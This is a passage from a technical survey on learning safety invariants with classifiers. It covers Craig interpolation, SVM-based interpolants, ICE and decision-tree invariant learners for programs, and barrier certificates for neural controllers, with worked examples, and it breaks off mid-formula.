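# Learning safety invariants with classifiers, for programs and for systems with neural controllers

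## What a safety invariant is, and how a classifier can propose one

A safety invariant is a set of states that a system cannot leave once inside. It contains every state the system can start in and no unsafe states, meaning those the system must avoid. Finding such a set proves that the system never reaches an unsafe state, without tracing individual runs. The idea comes from the verification of programs and circuits, and engineers also apply it to physical machines, including those controlled by neural networks.

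An invariant is usually much harder to find than to check. Since 2012, researchers have used classifiers to find invariants. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort points into two classes. Here the points are states labelled "good" or "bad", and the boundary the classifier draws is a guess at the edge of an invariant. A separate program, the checker, then has to prove the guess correct or return a state where it fails.

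### States, steps and inductive invariants

A state records everything that affects what the system does next. A program's state consists of the values of its variables and the line it has reached, while a vehicle's might be its position and velocity. A safety problem consists of an initial set of states, an unsafe set of states that the system must never reach, and a transition relation, which holds between s and s′ when the system can move from s to s′ in one step. The system is safe if no chain of steps leads from the initial set to the unsafe set. Checking every chain is generally impossible, because there may be infinitely many and each may be endless.

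An inductive invariant replaces the chains with three conditions, to which Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, gives these names:

- initiation: every initial state lies in the set;
- consecution: if s lies in the set and the system can step from s to s′, then s′ lies in the set;
- sufficiency: no unsafe state lies in the set.

Safety follows by induction from three conditions, each involving at most one step: the run starts in the invariant, each step keeps it there, and no state in the invariant is unsafe.

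Take a loop over two integers:

```
x = 0; y = 0
repeat any number of times: x = x + y; y = y + 1
```

Let the unsafe set be all states with x < 0. The loop passes through (0,0), (0,1), (1,2), (3,3), (6,4) and so on, and x never becomes negative. The obvious candidate, x ≥ 0, fails consecution because it includes (0,−1), a state the loop never visits but from which one step leads to (−1,0). The stronger formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" satisfies all three conditions. Rümmer's own example, a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, also shows that a property can hold throughout every run and still be too weak to satisfy consecution.

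A safe system has many inductive invariants. The smallest is the set of states the system can reach, and the largest is the set of all states from which it cannot reach an unsafe one (lecture slides, Graz University of Technology, 2026). In the loop above, the smallest contains only the points with y ≥ 0 and x = y(y−1)/2. The largest contains every point with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, and also the points with negative y where x is at least y(y−1)/2, which is large enough to keep the loop safe until y reaches zero. A learner can succeed by finding any of these invariants, so it does not have to reconstruct the exact set of reachable states, which may be very complicated.

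### Interpolants as guesses

Before anyone trained a classifier to propose invariants, model checkers (programs that prove or refute a property for all runs of a system) already obtained candidate invariants from logic, using Craig interpolants. If two formulas A and B cannot both be true, they have a Craig interpolant, which is a formula I such that A implies I, I contradicts B, and I uses only the variables that A and B share. The interpolant is a short explanation of why A and B are incompatible.

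McMillan (2003), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, used interpolants to find invariants. He started from bounded model checking, in which a solver looks for a path of at most k steps from the initial set to the unsafe set. If the solver finds none, the result covers only those k steps. McMillan split the formula for such a path into two parts. Formula A describes the states reached so far and one further step, and B describes the remaining steps, ending in an error. A and B share only the variables of the state where they meet, so the interpolant describes a set of states. That set contains every state the system can reach in the one step, and no unsafe state is reachable from it within the remaining steps.

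For the loop with one remaining step, A fixes the state at the cut as (0,1). B holds if x is negative at the cut (x < 0) or one step later (x + y < 0). The formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" is an interpolant for this pair and happens to be an inductive invariant. "x ≥ 0 and x + y ≥ 0" is also an interpolant, but it is not inductive, because it contains (2,−2), whose successor (0,−1) lies outside it. The definition of an interpolant does not require consecution, which is why Rümmer describes interpolants only as a source of invariant candidates.

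McMillan's procedure therefore adds the interpolant to the set of states reached so far and repeats the query from the enlarged set. If a new interpolant adds no new states, the accumulated set is an inductive invariant and the system is safe. If the solver finds a path to an error from an enlarged set, the error may be real, or the set may include states the system cannot reach, so the procedure starts again with a larger k. McMillan proved that a large enough k always exists for a finite system. Infinite state spaces typically violate the proof's assumptions, as Rümmer notes, but the method still tends to do well on them.

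Interpolation verified 19 of 20 properties of a Sun microprocessor design, while the standard symbolic method of the time verified none within 1,800 seconds per property. In *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited*, Beyer, Lee and Wendler (2025) still consider the algorithm state of the art for hardware, and they have adapted it to software.

These interpolants come from proofs. Rümmer gives a small example in linear arithmetic. Let A state that y − 1 ≥ 0 and z − x − 2y − 2 ≥ 0, and let B state that x ≥ 0 and 2 − z ≥ 0. Twice the first inequality plus the other three gives −2 ≥ 0, a contradiction. Adding only the terms from A gives the interpolant, z − x − 4 ≥ 0. The variable y, which appears only in A, has cancelled out. The method is exact, but it needs a suitable proof system for the kind of formula involved, and most verification engines do not handle non-linear arithmetic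 directly.

Sharma, Nori and Aiken (2012) made that last observation in *Interpolants as Classifiers*. They proposed another way to find interpolants and built the first interpolation algorithm on support vector machines. States that satisfy A become positive examples, states that satisfy B become negative ones, and an interpolant is a classifier that classifies all of them correctly.

### Support vector machines

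A support vector machine (SVM) separates two sets of labelled points with the widest possible margin. Let the points be x₁, …, xₙ, with labels lᵢ = +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. A flat boundary is the set of points where w·x + d = 0, for a weight vector w and a number d. Training solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to lᵢ(w·xᵢ + d) ≥ 1 for every i.

The constraint puts each point on the correct side of the boundary. The 1 on the right-hand side fixes the scale, since multiplying w and d by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary. At this scale the nearest points lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a shorter weight vector means a wider margin. The problem is convex, and standard software solves it efficiently whenever a separating boundary exists. Many classifiers tolerate some errors on their training data because the data are noisy. Sharma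 and colleagues required a classifier that makes none, because a formula that is wrong on even one sample cannot be an interpolant.

Suppose the loop has produced the positive examples (0,0), (0,1), (1,2) and (3,3), and that the negative examples are (−1,0), which is unsafe, and (0,−1), which leads to (−1,0). The optimum is w = (2,2) and d = 1, which gives the line x + y = −½. Only (0,0) and the two negative examples lie exactly on the edge of the margin. These three points are the support vectors, and they alone determine the line. Moving the other three points on their side of the margin, or removing them, would not change it. Sharma and colleagues note that every parallel line within the margin also separates the samples correctly, so a verification tool can shift the boundary to get a stronger or weaker formula.

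Since x and y are integers, the resulting candidate is x + y ≥ 0. It classifies all six samples correctly but is not an invariant, because it contains the unsafe state (−1,5) and the state (2,−2), from which the loop steps outside it. More samples would not help, because no single straight line gives a safety invariant for this loop. Any tilted or horizontal boundary leaves some states with negative x on the good side, and a vertical one can at best express x ≥ 0, which fails consecution.

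Kernels allow the boundary to be curved. In the solution of the training problem, w is a weighted sum of the support vectors, so training and prediction use the points only through inner products such as xᵢ·x. One can replace each inner product with a kernel function K(xᵢ, x) that equals the inner product of two longer feature vectors, without computing those vectors. For the kernel (xᵢ·x + 1)², the features are, up to constant factors, all products of at most two coordinates, so a flat boundary in feature space is a quadratic curve in the original space. For the loop, the quadratic inequality 2x ≥ y² − y is an inductive invariant by itself. It holds at the start, and each step adds 2y to both sides, so it continues to hold. Since y² − y is never negative for an integer y, x cannot be negative either. Whether training finds this curve or another one that fits the samples depends on which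 samples it gets.

### Right on every sample

The training problem has one constraint for each sample, but initiation, consecution and sufficiency must hold for all states, of which there are usually infinitely many. A classifier can satisfy every training constraint while its boundary lies anywhere between the samples. Drawing more random samples can support a statistical claim, such as that the classifier errs on fewer than one state in a million. Safety requires more, because the system may still reach a state where the classifier errs, and a single visit is enough to break the guarantee.

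Consecution poses a further difficulty because it concerns pairs of states. In the loop, the state (5,1) and its successor (6,2) are both unreachable and harmless, so neither has a correct label. A candidate that contained (5,1) but not (6,2) would still violate consecution, and there would be no way to tell which state it had misplaced. Later learners for programs use such pairs, called implication counterexamples, directly as training data.

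The checker therefore searches all states for a violation: an initial state outside the candidate, an unsafe state inside it, or a step from inside to outside. For programs, the checker is usually an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data has a solution. If the checker proves that no violation exists, the candidate is an inductive invariant, even though the learner that proposed it can make mistakes. If it finds a violation, the offending state goes into the training data and the learner proposes a new candidate. This loop is called counterexample-guided synthesis.

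### Barrier certificates for continuous motion

A program moves in steps and a physical system moves continuously, under a differential equation ẋ = f(x), but the two can have similar invariants. If x in the loop above is a vehicle's distance from a wall and y is its velocity, positive when the vehicle moves away, the loop describes a vehicle braking as hard as it can. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, works out the continuous version. A vehicle that touches the wall at speed cannot stop in time, so a controller cannot maintain the condition "distance p at least 0" from every state that satisfies it. With acceleration limited to u_max, a vehicle approaching at velocity v needs p ≥ v²/(2u_max). The edge of the loop's largest invariant is nearly the same parabola.

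What continuous time lacks is a next state, so consecution needs a substitute. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B of the state such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B strictly decreases along the motion wherever B(x) = 0, that is, ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 there.

The set where B ≤ 0 then serves as the inductive invariant. A trajectory can leave it only through a point where B is zero and about to become positive, and B cannot be strictly decreasing at such a point.

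The word "strictly" matters because a weaker condition, that B not increase where it is zero, does not guarantee safety by itself. Prajna and Jadbabaie's 2004 paper, *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, stated a theorem that required only this weaker condition. Konda, Ames and Coogan give a counterexample to conditions of that kind in *Characterizing Safety*. With the signs used here, it is B(x) = x³ and ẋ = 1. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the weaker condition holds, but the state still moves from negative x through zero into positive x. Also requiring the gradient of B to be nonzero on the boundary repairs the weaker condition. The strict inequality makes that requirement unnecessary, and Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), among others, use it as the definition in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for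 Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*.

When f is polynomial and the sets are described by polynomials, convex optimisation can search for a polynomial B, as Prajna and Jadbabaie did. A system with a neural network inside f is generally not polynomial.

### The closed loop and its two learned objects

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its state x changes according to ẋ = f(x, u), where u is the control input. A neural controller is a neural network N that computes the input from the state, u = N(x). Plant and controller together form the closed loop, ẋ = f(x, N(x)), and safety is a property of this combination. Many papers work in discrete time. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, defines a neural feedback system with a time step, a set of admissible disturbances and a fixed number of steps over which it must stay safe. A safety invariant, if one can be found,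 also guarantees safety at all later times.

For example, a neural network N might control the plant ẋ = x + u by setting u = N(x). Without control, x moves away from zero. The plant starts with |x| ≤ ½, and |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe. The function B(x) = x² − 1 is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, and its rate of change is 2x(x + N(x)). Since B is zero only at x = 1 and x = −1, the proof only requires checking that N(1) < −1 and N(−1) > 1, which takes two evaluations of the network. With two or more state variables, the set where B is zero is a curve or a surface, and the checker needs guaranteed bounds on the network's output over all of it.

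In this example a person wrote B down and only the controller was learned. In the integer loop, the program contained no network, and training produced the candidate invariant. A closed loop can also have both a learned controller and a learned certificate, as in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), where a control policy determines the motion and a separate network serves as the barrier function. The controller is part of the system, so a proof must cover its actual behaviour, however odd. The certificate is only evidence of safety. If it fails, one can train another, and the failure leaves open whether the system is safe.

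Controllers and certificates both need to be checked over all relevant states, though it is tempting to rely on samples. Kim notes that a controlled system can succeed in a million trials and still fail on the next if nobody has proved invariance. Kranzlmüller and colleagues point out that the usual training losses for certificates evaluate a network at finitely many points and so guarantee nothing. The form of the network can also cause problems. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, have kinks where no derivative exists, so *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) has to restate the decrease condition region by region.

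The third barrier condition multiplies the gradient of B by a motion that depends on N, so a violation does not by itself show whether B or N is at fault. Training B and N together allows either one to change to remove the violation. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller and a certificate together, but for stability (settling at a rest point) rather than safety. If the final condition on the region of guaranteed convergence fails, its algorithm rejects the controller and retrains both.

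## Support vector machines as a source of interpolants, 2012

Sharma and colleagues introduce their method with a program that has two loops:

```
x = 0; y = 0
repeat any number of times: x = x + 1; y = y + 1
while x ≠ 0: x = x − 1; y = y − 1
if y ≠ 0: error
```

The variables x and y start equal and always change by the same amount, so x = y is an inductive invariant of both loops. This invariant is enough to prove that the program never reaches the error, because the second loop ends only when x = 0, and y must then be 0 too.

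The method looks for this formula in a short piece of the program's behaviour. Formula A describes the values of x and y after at most one pass through the first loop, which can only be (0,0) or (1,1). Formula B describes the values from which at most one pass through the second loop leads to the error. These are (0,y) for any y other than 0, and (1,y) for any y other than 1. An interpolant must be true at both points of A and false at every point of B. The formula x = y meets this requirement, and so does "x = y and x ≤ 1", but only the first is an invariant, because the second becomes false after a second pass through the first loop. Sharma and colleagues expected a classifier to find the more general interpolant, because a good classifier also predicts the labels of points outside its training data.

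### From samples to half-spaces

Their simplest procedure, Basic, works in four steps:

1. Ask an SMT solver for solutions of A, a new one each time, and keep the values of the shared variables as good points.
2. Do the same with B to get bad points.
3. Train an SVM on the two sets.
4. Write the boundary as an inequality w·x + d ≥ 0, and round off numerical noise (4.9996 becomes 5).

The result is a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. It classifies every sample correctly if a flat boundary can separate the samples and the rounding changes no label. Basic's two weaknesses are that such a boundary may not exist and that a boundary separating the samples may still fail to separate A from B.

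The first problem already occurs in the two-loop program. Suppose the solver returns the good points (0,0) and (1,1) and the bad points (0,1) and (1,0). The good points lie on one diagonal of a square and the bad points on the other, so no straight line separates the two pairs.

The second procedure, SVM-I, handles such cases with several half-spaces. It starts with the formula "true", which accepts every point and so misclassifies every bad one. It then picks any misclassified bad point b, trains an SVM to separate b alone from all the good points, and adds the resulting half-space to the formula with an "and". Every bad point outside the new half-space now has the right label. The procedure keeps adding half-spaces in this way until no misclassified points remain.

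In the example, let SVM-I pick (0,1) first. The good points lie on the line y = x and the bad point on the parallel line y = x + 1, so the boundary with the widest margin runs midway between them, at 2y = 2x + 1. The half-space below it excludes (0,1) but still contains (1,0). A second round separates (1,0) from the good points with the line 2y = 2x − 1. The conjunction is

2y ≤ 2x + 1 and 2y ≥ 2x − 1.

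For integers this is the same as x = y, but for real numbers it is a band around that line. The band contains points such as (0, 0.4), from which the program would reach the error. Sharma and colleagues therefore move each boundary, parallel to itself, until it touches the good points. The two inequalities become 2y ≤ 2x and 2y ≥ 2x, which together give x = y.

Sharma and colleagues prove that SVM-I finds a conjunction of half-spaces that classifies all the samples correctly whenever one exists. If such a conjunction exists, each bad point violates at least one of its half-spaces, and that half-space contains all the good points. A single flat boundary can therefore separate any one bad point from the good ones, and the SVM will find one. Each round handles at least one bad point, so there are at most as many rounds as bad points. The final formula depends on the order in which SVM-I picks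 the bad points.

### What half-spaces cannot express, and what is hard to learn

Some formula always separates two finite sets of samples, because one can list the good points and join them with "or", as in "the state is (0,0) or it is (1,1)". Such a formula is useless as an invariant because it covers only the listed points. To rule it out, Sharma and colleagues accept only a conjunction or a disjunction of half-spaces. They obtain disjunctions by swapping the labels, running SVM-I and negating the result.

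The restriction excludes some simple cases. On a number line, let 0 and 2 be good and 1 and 3 bad. No conjunction separates them, because 1 lies between two good points, and no disjunction does, because 2 lies between two bad ones. The method therefore cannot find an invariant such as "x is even". For programs that need both "and" and "or", Sharma and colleagues suggest first using existing techniques to rewrite the loops so that each new loop needs only a conjunction.

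SVM-I is also not designed to minimize the number of half-spaces, which would be much harder. Megiddo proved in 1988, in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, that deciding whether two half-spaces are enough to separate two sets of points is NP-complete. His proof turns a question about Boolean formulas into one about points. It places the points so that, after scaling, each coefficient of the two boundaries must lie between 6 and 7 or between −7 and −6, and corresponding coefficients have opposite signs. The signs stand for true and false, and one more good point per clause rules out the assignments that make the clause false. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if both the number of half-spaces and the number of dimensions are fixed. SVM-I avoids the difficulty by using up to one half-space per bad point.

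Sharma and colleagues also mention a limit on learning. Unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn intersections of even two half-spaces from arbitrarily distributed examples. This result applies to learners that must answer with two half-spaces. It doesn't cover learners that may answer with any classifier, but *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2024) notes that no polynomial-time algorithm was known for that case either. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman and Patel, 2026) gave the first algorithm that beats exponential time for two half-spaces. For k half-spaces in n dimensions, it takes time 2^(√n·(log n)^O(k)), which is still far from polynomial. These results matter less for interpolation because they concern accurate prediction on new examples, whereas an interpolation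 procedure can have its candidate checked and learn from the errors.

### The sound procedure, and why it may not stop

The third procedure, Interpolant, adds the check. It runs Basic, with SVM-I in place of the single SVM, to get a candidate H. It then asks an SMT solver two questions:

- Does A have a solution outside H? If so, that solution becomes a new good point.
- Does B have a solution inside H? If so, that solution becomes a new bad point.

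After a new point it trains again. If both answers are no, it returns H.

The procedure provably terminates if and only if its output is an interpolant. If the answer to both questions is "no", then A implies H and H contradicts B, and H uses only shared variables by construction. So the procedure never returns a wrong formula, but it is not guaranteed to return one. H is right on all the old points, so every counterexample is a new point. The procedure must therefore stop if A and B allow only finitely many points and a conjunction can separate them, but with infinitely many points it can run forever.

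Moving the boundary produced the exact formula x = y in the two-loop program, but it can also prevent termination, as a one-variable example over the real numbers shows. Let A be x ≤ 0 and B be x ≥ 1, and start with the good point −1 and the bad point 1. If the procedure moves the boundary up to the good point, the candidate is x ≤ −1. The solver may then return −½, −¼, −⅛ and so on, so that the candidates approach x ≤ 0 without reaching it. The original SVM boundary, midway between the first two points, gives x ≤ 0 at once.

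*Beautiful Interpolants* (Albarghouthi and McMillan, 2013) reported that SVMs were highly sensitive to the choice of samples. In practice, the procedure often diverged, for example because new samples approached the edge of a region without ever reaching it.

Interpolant also leaves consecution unchecked, so a verifier still has to find out whether the formula it returns is an inductive invariant.

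### Ten small programs

Sharma and colleagues wrote a prototype in 1,000 lines of C++, using the SVM library libsvm and the SMT solver Z3. They set libsvm's penalty for training errors very high to keep the classifier from mislabeling the samples. They tested the prototype on ten programs of 8 to 22 lines from the verification literature. For each program, they considered paths that go through the loops once, and wrote A and B by hand.

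In the first experiment, the prototype collected at most ten good and ten bad points before training. In the second, it started with one of each and added a counterexample per round. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues ran the OpenSMT solver's interpolation procedure. The table gives OpenSMT's formulas in simplified form.

| Program | Lines | From 11 to 20 samples | Starting from two samples | OpenSMT |
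|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1a | 20 | x = y | x = y and y ≥ 0 (4 rounds) | (x = 1 and y = 1) or (x ≤ 0 and y = 0) |
| ex1 | 22 | xa + 2ya ≥ 0 | same (4) | same |
| f2 | 18 | 3x ≥ y | same (12) | 3x + 1 ≥ y |
| nec1 | 17 | x ≤ 8 | same (9) | failed |
| nec2 | 22 | x < y | same (2) | same |
| nec3 | 15 | y ≤ 9 | same (1) | same |
| nec4 | 22 | x = y | same (4) | x = y or y = 0 |
| nec5 | 9 | s ≥ 0 | same (1) | same |
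| pldi08 | 10 | x < 0 or y > 0 | 6x < y (1) | y > x |
| fse06 | 8 | x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 | same (2) | x + y ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 |

With 11 to 20 samples, the first candidate was an interpolant for each of the ten programs, and each run took about 0.02 seconds. OpenSMT was about as fast, but Sharma and colleagues report that it missed the loop invariant for f1a, pldi08 and fse06. Its formula for f1a holds at (1,1) but not at (2,2), so it covers little more than a single pass through the loop. The program fse06 needs the same invariant as the loop in the previous section, "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0". An earlier verification tool, Yogi, does not terminate on fse06 because it cannot find that invariant.

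The invariant of the program pldi08 is the disjunction "x < 0 or y > 0", which the prototype found from 17 samples by swapping the labels. When it started with only two samples, it proposed 6x < y. This formula happened to separate all of A from all of B, so the solver found no counterexample and the procedure stopped after one round. The formula is a correct interpolant for paths that go through the loop once, but it generalises badly, which the check could not detect because it covers only those paths. Sharma and colleagues concluded that it is better to start with a reasonable number of samples.

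The experiment was meant only to test whether the method can work, and it showed that it can. The programs were tiny, and no verification tool called the procedure. In every program except pldi08, the assertions followed from conjunctions of linear inequalities.

### A linear answer to a non-linear problem

Sampling helps when A contains arithmetic that a solver handles poorly. Sharma and colleagues constructed a program that picks any number z, sets x = 4 sin²z and y = 4 cos²z, and reaches an error if x = 2 and y ≠ 2. One can find solutions of A without a solver by choosing random values of z and computing x and y. Formula B is linear, so an SMT solver can find the bad points.

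All the good points, such as (1,3) and (3,1), lie on the line x + y = 4. Given these two points and the bad points (2,3) and (2,1), SVM-I separates (2,3) from the good points with the line x + y = 4.5, and (2,1) with x + y = 3.5. Moving both boundaries to the good points gives x + y ≤ 4 and x + y ≥ 4, hence x + y = 4. If the assignments to x and y are inside a loop, the same formula is a loop invariant.

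According to Sharma and colleagues, one good point on either side of (2,2), one bad point above it and one below are enough, and further samples change nothing. This holds only if the bad points are close enough. If (2,10) replaces (2,3), the only good point nearest to it is (1,3), the boundary tilts, and the moved half-space becomes x + 7y ≤ 22. Bad points such as (2, 2.5) then still satisfy the formula, so the procedure needs another round.

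Finding x + y = 4 takes only a few evaluations of sine and cosine, but proving it correct requires two checks. The first is easy, because if x = 2 and x + y = 4, then y = 2, which contradicts B. The second, that A implies x + y = 4, must hold for every real z, and a prover needs the identity sin²z + cos²z = 1 to establish it. Sharma and colleagues warn that this step can become intractable for arbitrary non-linear formulas. In an earlier technical report, they added that the problem is still decidable, citing Tarski's elimination method for the real numbers. That method covers polynomials but not sine and cosine, and the published paper omits the remark.

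The program nec1 is less artificial. OpenSMT failed on the program's non-linear multiplications, but the linear formula x ≤ 8 is enough to prove the assertions.

### Proofs or samples

The older method extracts an interpolant from a proof that A and B contradict each other. For linear inequalities over the real numbers, Farkas's lemma guarantees that every contradiction has a proof by weighted sum, like the one in the previous section, so the extraction always succeeds and its result needs no further check.

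Interpolation from proofs also handles many formulas that SVM-I cannot. Rümmer describes rules that split a disjunction into cases and join the resulting interpolants, with "or" if the disjunction is in A and with "and" if it is in B, so the results can mix the two freely. Similar rules exist for integers, arrays and other data types. The smallest version of one of Rümmer's integer examples has only one interpolant, up to equivalence, namely that y or y + 1 is a multiple of 4. Good and bad values of y alternate along the number line, so neither a conjunction nor a disjunction of half-spaces can express it. Rümmer adds that proofs tend to use only the relevant facts, which helps their interpolants to generalise. Beyer and colleagues list BLAST, CPAchecker and UFO among the software verifiers built on Craig interpolation.

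The argument for using samples is that an SMT solver's proof can miss a simple fact that covers every case, because the solver usually splits a formula into cases and refutes them one at a time. Albarghouthi and McMillan illustrate this with a region A shaped like a staircase, made of three pieces with corners at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), and a region B above it. The inequality x + y ≤ 4 separates the two regions, but MathSAT produced a formula with eight inequalities that traces the steps, and its formulas grew as the staircase got longer. Exact methods can overfit even more. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) notes that the strongest interpolants, which quantifier elimination can compute, fit exactly the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on.

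Albarghouthi and McMillan adopted the idea of learning from samples, but each of their samples is a whole piece of A or B, a region bounded by flat sides. They use a linear program to look for one half-space that separates several pieces at once. In the staircase example, the first two pieces gave y ≤ 2.5. The solver refuted this with the point (1,3), and adding the piece that contains this point gave x + y ≤ 4. Unlike the SVM version, this procedure always terminates, because a formula has only finitely many pieces.

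Combined with the verification tool Duality, the new method proved all 30 programs in a set that requires non-trivial numerical invariants. CPAchecker and UFO, which use interpolants from proofs, each proved 17 within a minute per program. On the two-loop program with each loop unrolled ten times, Z3 needed 160 seconds to show that A and B conflict, and the new method needed 1.4 seconds. The new method was much slower on a program with few execution paths. With 12 passes through that program's loop, it reduced the interpolant from 447 symbols to 2 but took 7.3 seconds instead of 0.5. With 24 passes, the interpolants were about equally long, and it took 138 seconds instead of 0.9.

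## Learning inductive invariants for programs, from 2014

An interpolant only has to separate two sets of states, but an inductive invariant must also satisfy consecution, which means that no step of the program may lead out of it. For example, suppose x starts at 0, the loop adds 2 on each pass, and 7 is the only unsafe value. After two passes, the good samples are 0, 2 and 4, and the bad sample is 7. An SVM puts the boundary halfway between 4 and 7, which gives the candidate x ≤ 5.5. This candidate classifies all four samples correctly, but it fails consecution because the next pass takes x from 4 to 6.

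Since the program reaches 6, one can label 6 good and train again, which gives the candidate x ≤ 6.5. This is not an invariant, because the program steps from 6 to 8. Once 8 is also labelled good, no half-space separates the samples, because 7 lies between two good points. The disjunction "x ≤ 6 or x ≥ 8" separates them, but it contains 5, from which the next step reaches 7. For the same reason, an invariant cannot contain 3, 1 or any negative odd number, although it must contain 0, 2, 4 and 6. No conjunction or disjunction of half-spaces meets these requirements.

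The classifier's language can't express the obvious invariant, "x is even". A formula that mixes "and" and "or" freely can express a clumsier one: x is 0, 2, 4 or 6, or x ≥ 8. No step leaves this set, but the formula gets longer as the unsafe value grows. If 1,000,001 were unsafe instead of 7, the formula would have to list about 500,000 separate points. So the learner needs information about steps as well as states, and a language in which a short invariant exists.

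### Counterexamples that come in pairs

In this example, 6 had an obvious label because the program reaches it. Often neither state in a broken step has an obvious label. An example is the step from (5,1) to (6,2) in the first section's loop, which adds y to x and then adds 1 to y.

*ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a C program that scans an array of 100 elements and sets j to 1 when it finds a 1. The program may assume that position p, which is from 25 to 74, holds a 1. The invariant is "if i > p, then j = 1", where i is the current position. Given samples with i close to 0 or close to 100, a learner could easily propose "if i > 50, then j = 1". This fits every sample, but it fails when i goes from 50 to 51 while p = 25 and j = 0.

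Many earlier learning algorithms arbitrarily labelled one of the two states, which can rule out correct invariants. In the first section's loop, labelling (5,1) bad rules out the invariant "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", and labelling (6,2) good rules out another invariant, the exact set of reachable states.

ICE, which stands for examples, counter-examples and implications, avoids the choice by giving the learner the whole pair. The checker can refute a candidate in three ways:

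- A positive counterexample is a state that every invariant must contain, such as an initial state that the candidate leaves out. The next candidate must contain it.
- A negative counterexample is a state that no invariant may contain, such as an unsafe state inside the candidate. The next candidate must exclude it.
- An implication counterexample is a pair (s, s′) in which the program steps from s, inside the candidate, to s′, outside it. If the next candidate contains s, it must also contain s′.

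An implication allows the learner to put both states inside, both outside, or only s′ inside. An ordinary classifier can't represent this choice in its training data, because each training point has one fixed label. In the SVM's training problem, the label lᵢ in the constraint lᵢ(w·xᵢ + d) ≥ 1 is a known number. With implications, training would have to choose labels as well as a boundary, and the problem would no longer be convex. Each pair can be satisfied by excluding s or including s′, so k pairs can give up to 2ᵏ combinations.

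The choice is easy if the formulas are conjunctions of conditions from a fixed list. The learner starts with the smallest set that contains all the positive examples. If that set contains the first state of a pair, every other candidate must contain it too, so the learner adds the second state to the positive examples and repeats. Garg and colleagues point out that an older algorithm, Houdini, already worked this way. With arbitrary combinations of "and" and "or", there is usually no single smallest set that generalises, so the learner has to search.

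Their own learner uses an SMT solver for that search. It builds formulas from inequalities of the form ±u ± v ≤ c, where u and v are program variables, and fixes a template, meaning an arrangement of "and" and "or" and a maximum size for the constants. The solver looks for a formula that matches the template and fits all the counterexamples so far. Each template allows only finitely many formulas, and the learner never proposes the same one twice, because each failure adds a counterexample that the old formula violates. When no formula in the template fits, the learner moves to a larger template. If some combination of these inequalities is an invariant, the learner therefore finds an invariant after finitely many rounds, whichever counterexamples the checker returns. Garg and colleagues call this guarantee strong convergence, and the SVM procedure of 2012 lacked it.

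The tool found an invariant for each of 34 small programs, in at most 14.2 seconds. An earlier learner that used only good and bad samples failed on eight of them, and its success depended heavily on the test runs that supplied the samples.

### Decision trees, with and without implications

Solving for a formula takes a lot of computation as the sample grows, and decision trees need much less to train. Each inner node compares a number, called a feature, with a threshold, and each leaf is labelled good or bad. The tests on a path to a good leaf form a conjunction, and the tree is the disjunction of these conjunctions. Standard algorithms build the tree from the top. At each node they choose the test that best separates the good samples from the bad, and they never revise a choice.

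Krishna, Puhrsch and Wies (2015), in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees*, used such an algorithm without implications. Their features were mostly the program variables and the sums and differences of pairs of variables. In one of their examples, x starts at 0 and y at any nonzero number. Each iteration of the loop moves y one unit towards 0 and x one unit in the opposite direction, and x must not be 0 when the loop ends. The tree splits twice on x + y and gives "x + y ≤ −0.5 or x + y > 0.5", which for integers means x + y ≠ 0. This is an invariant because the sum starts nonzero and the loop never changes it.

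Krishna and colleagues tested their tool on 22 programs, drawn at random from those that were hard for at least one other tool. It solved all 22, while the 2014 ICE tool solved 12. With enough samples, the tree learner also inferred correct invariants without a refinement loop.

The tool ran each program from all permitted starting states within a range to collect good states, and from states near those to collect bad ones. Krishna and colleagues increased the range, the number of loop passes and the distance until the samples were sufficient to prove the program correct. A failed proof could still lead to more data, although the data did not include the step that had failed. Sampling could also be slow, taking 14.61 of the 14.62 seconds on one program.

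Krishna and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why large samples help. For trees with at most K nodes over d variables, a sample whose size grows roughly as K·d·log K/ε is enough to keep the error below ε with high probability. The theorem assumes that the samples follow the same distribution as the states used to measure the error, which they say is hard to justify here. Even a tiny error rate could leave a program step that violates the invariant. They expect sampling without refinement to become difficult for more complex programs.

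Features can also fix the problem with "x is even". The tree can test the remainder of a variable only if someone supplies it as a feature, so Krishna and colleagues added remainders such as x mod 2. In the example with unsafe value 7, once the samples include 6, 7 and 8, no single threshold on x separates good from bad, but the test "x mod 2 ≤ 0.5" does. Four of the 22 programs needed remainders, and the ICE tool and three conventional verifiers failed on all four.

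In 2016, Garg, Neider and colleagues, in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, extended the training algorithm to implications. Their learner, ICE-DT, works as follows:

1. It starts with the states in implications unlabelled, except where a known label settles them.
2. It chooses a test, splits the samples, and builds the left subtree before the right one.
3. When a group contains no bad states, it makes a good leaf and labels every unlabelled state there good. When a group contains no good states, it makes a bad leaf and labels them bad.
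4. It passes each new label along the implications. If s is good, s′ becomes good, and if s′ is bad, s becomes bad. These labels then affect the rest of the tree.

The finished tree always satisfies every implication, however the learner chooses its tests, but the choice affects the size of the tree and whether the loop ends. When the learner ignored implications in choosing tests, it failed to converge even on some simple programs, and its trees were 20% larger on average.

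One remedy is to estimate how likely an unlabelled state is to turn out good. With p good states, n bad ones and i implications between unlabelled states, Garg, Neider and colleagues take the probability q that a random state is good to be the positive solution of

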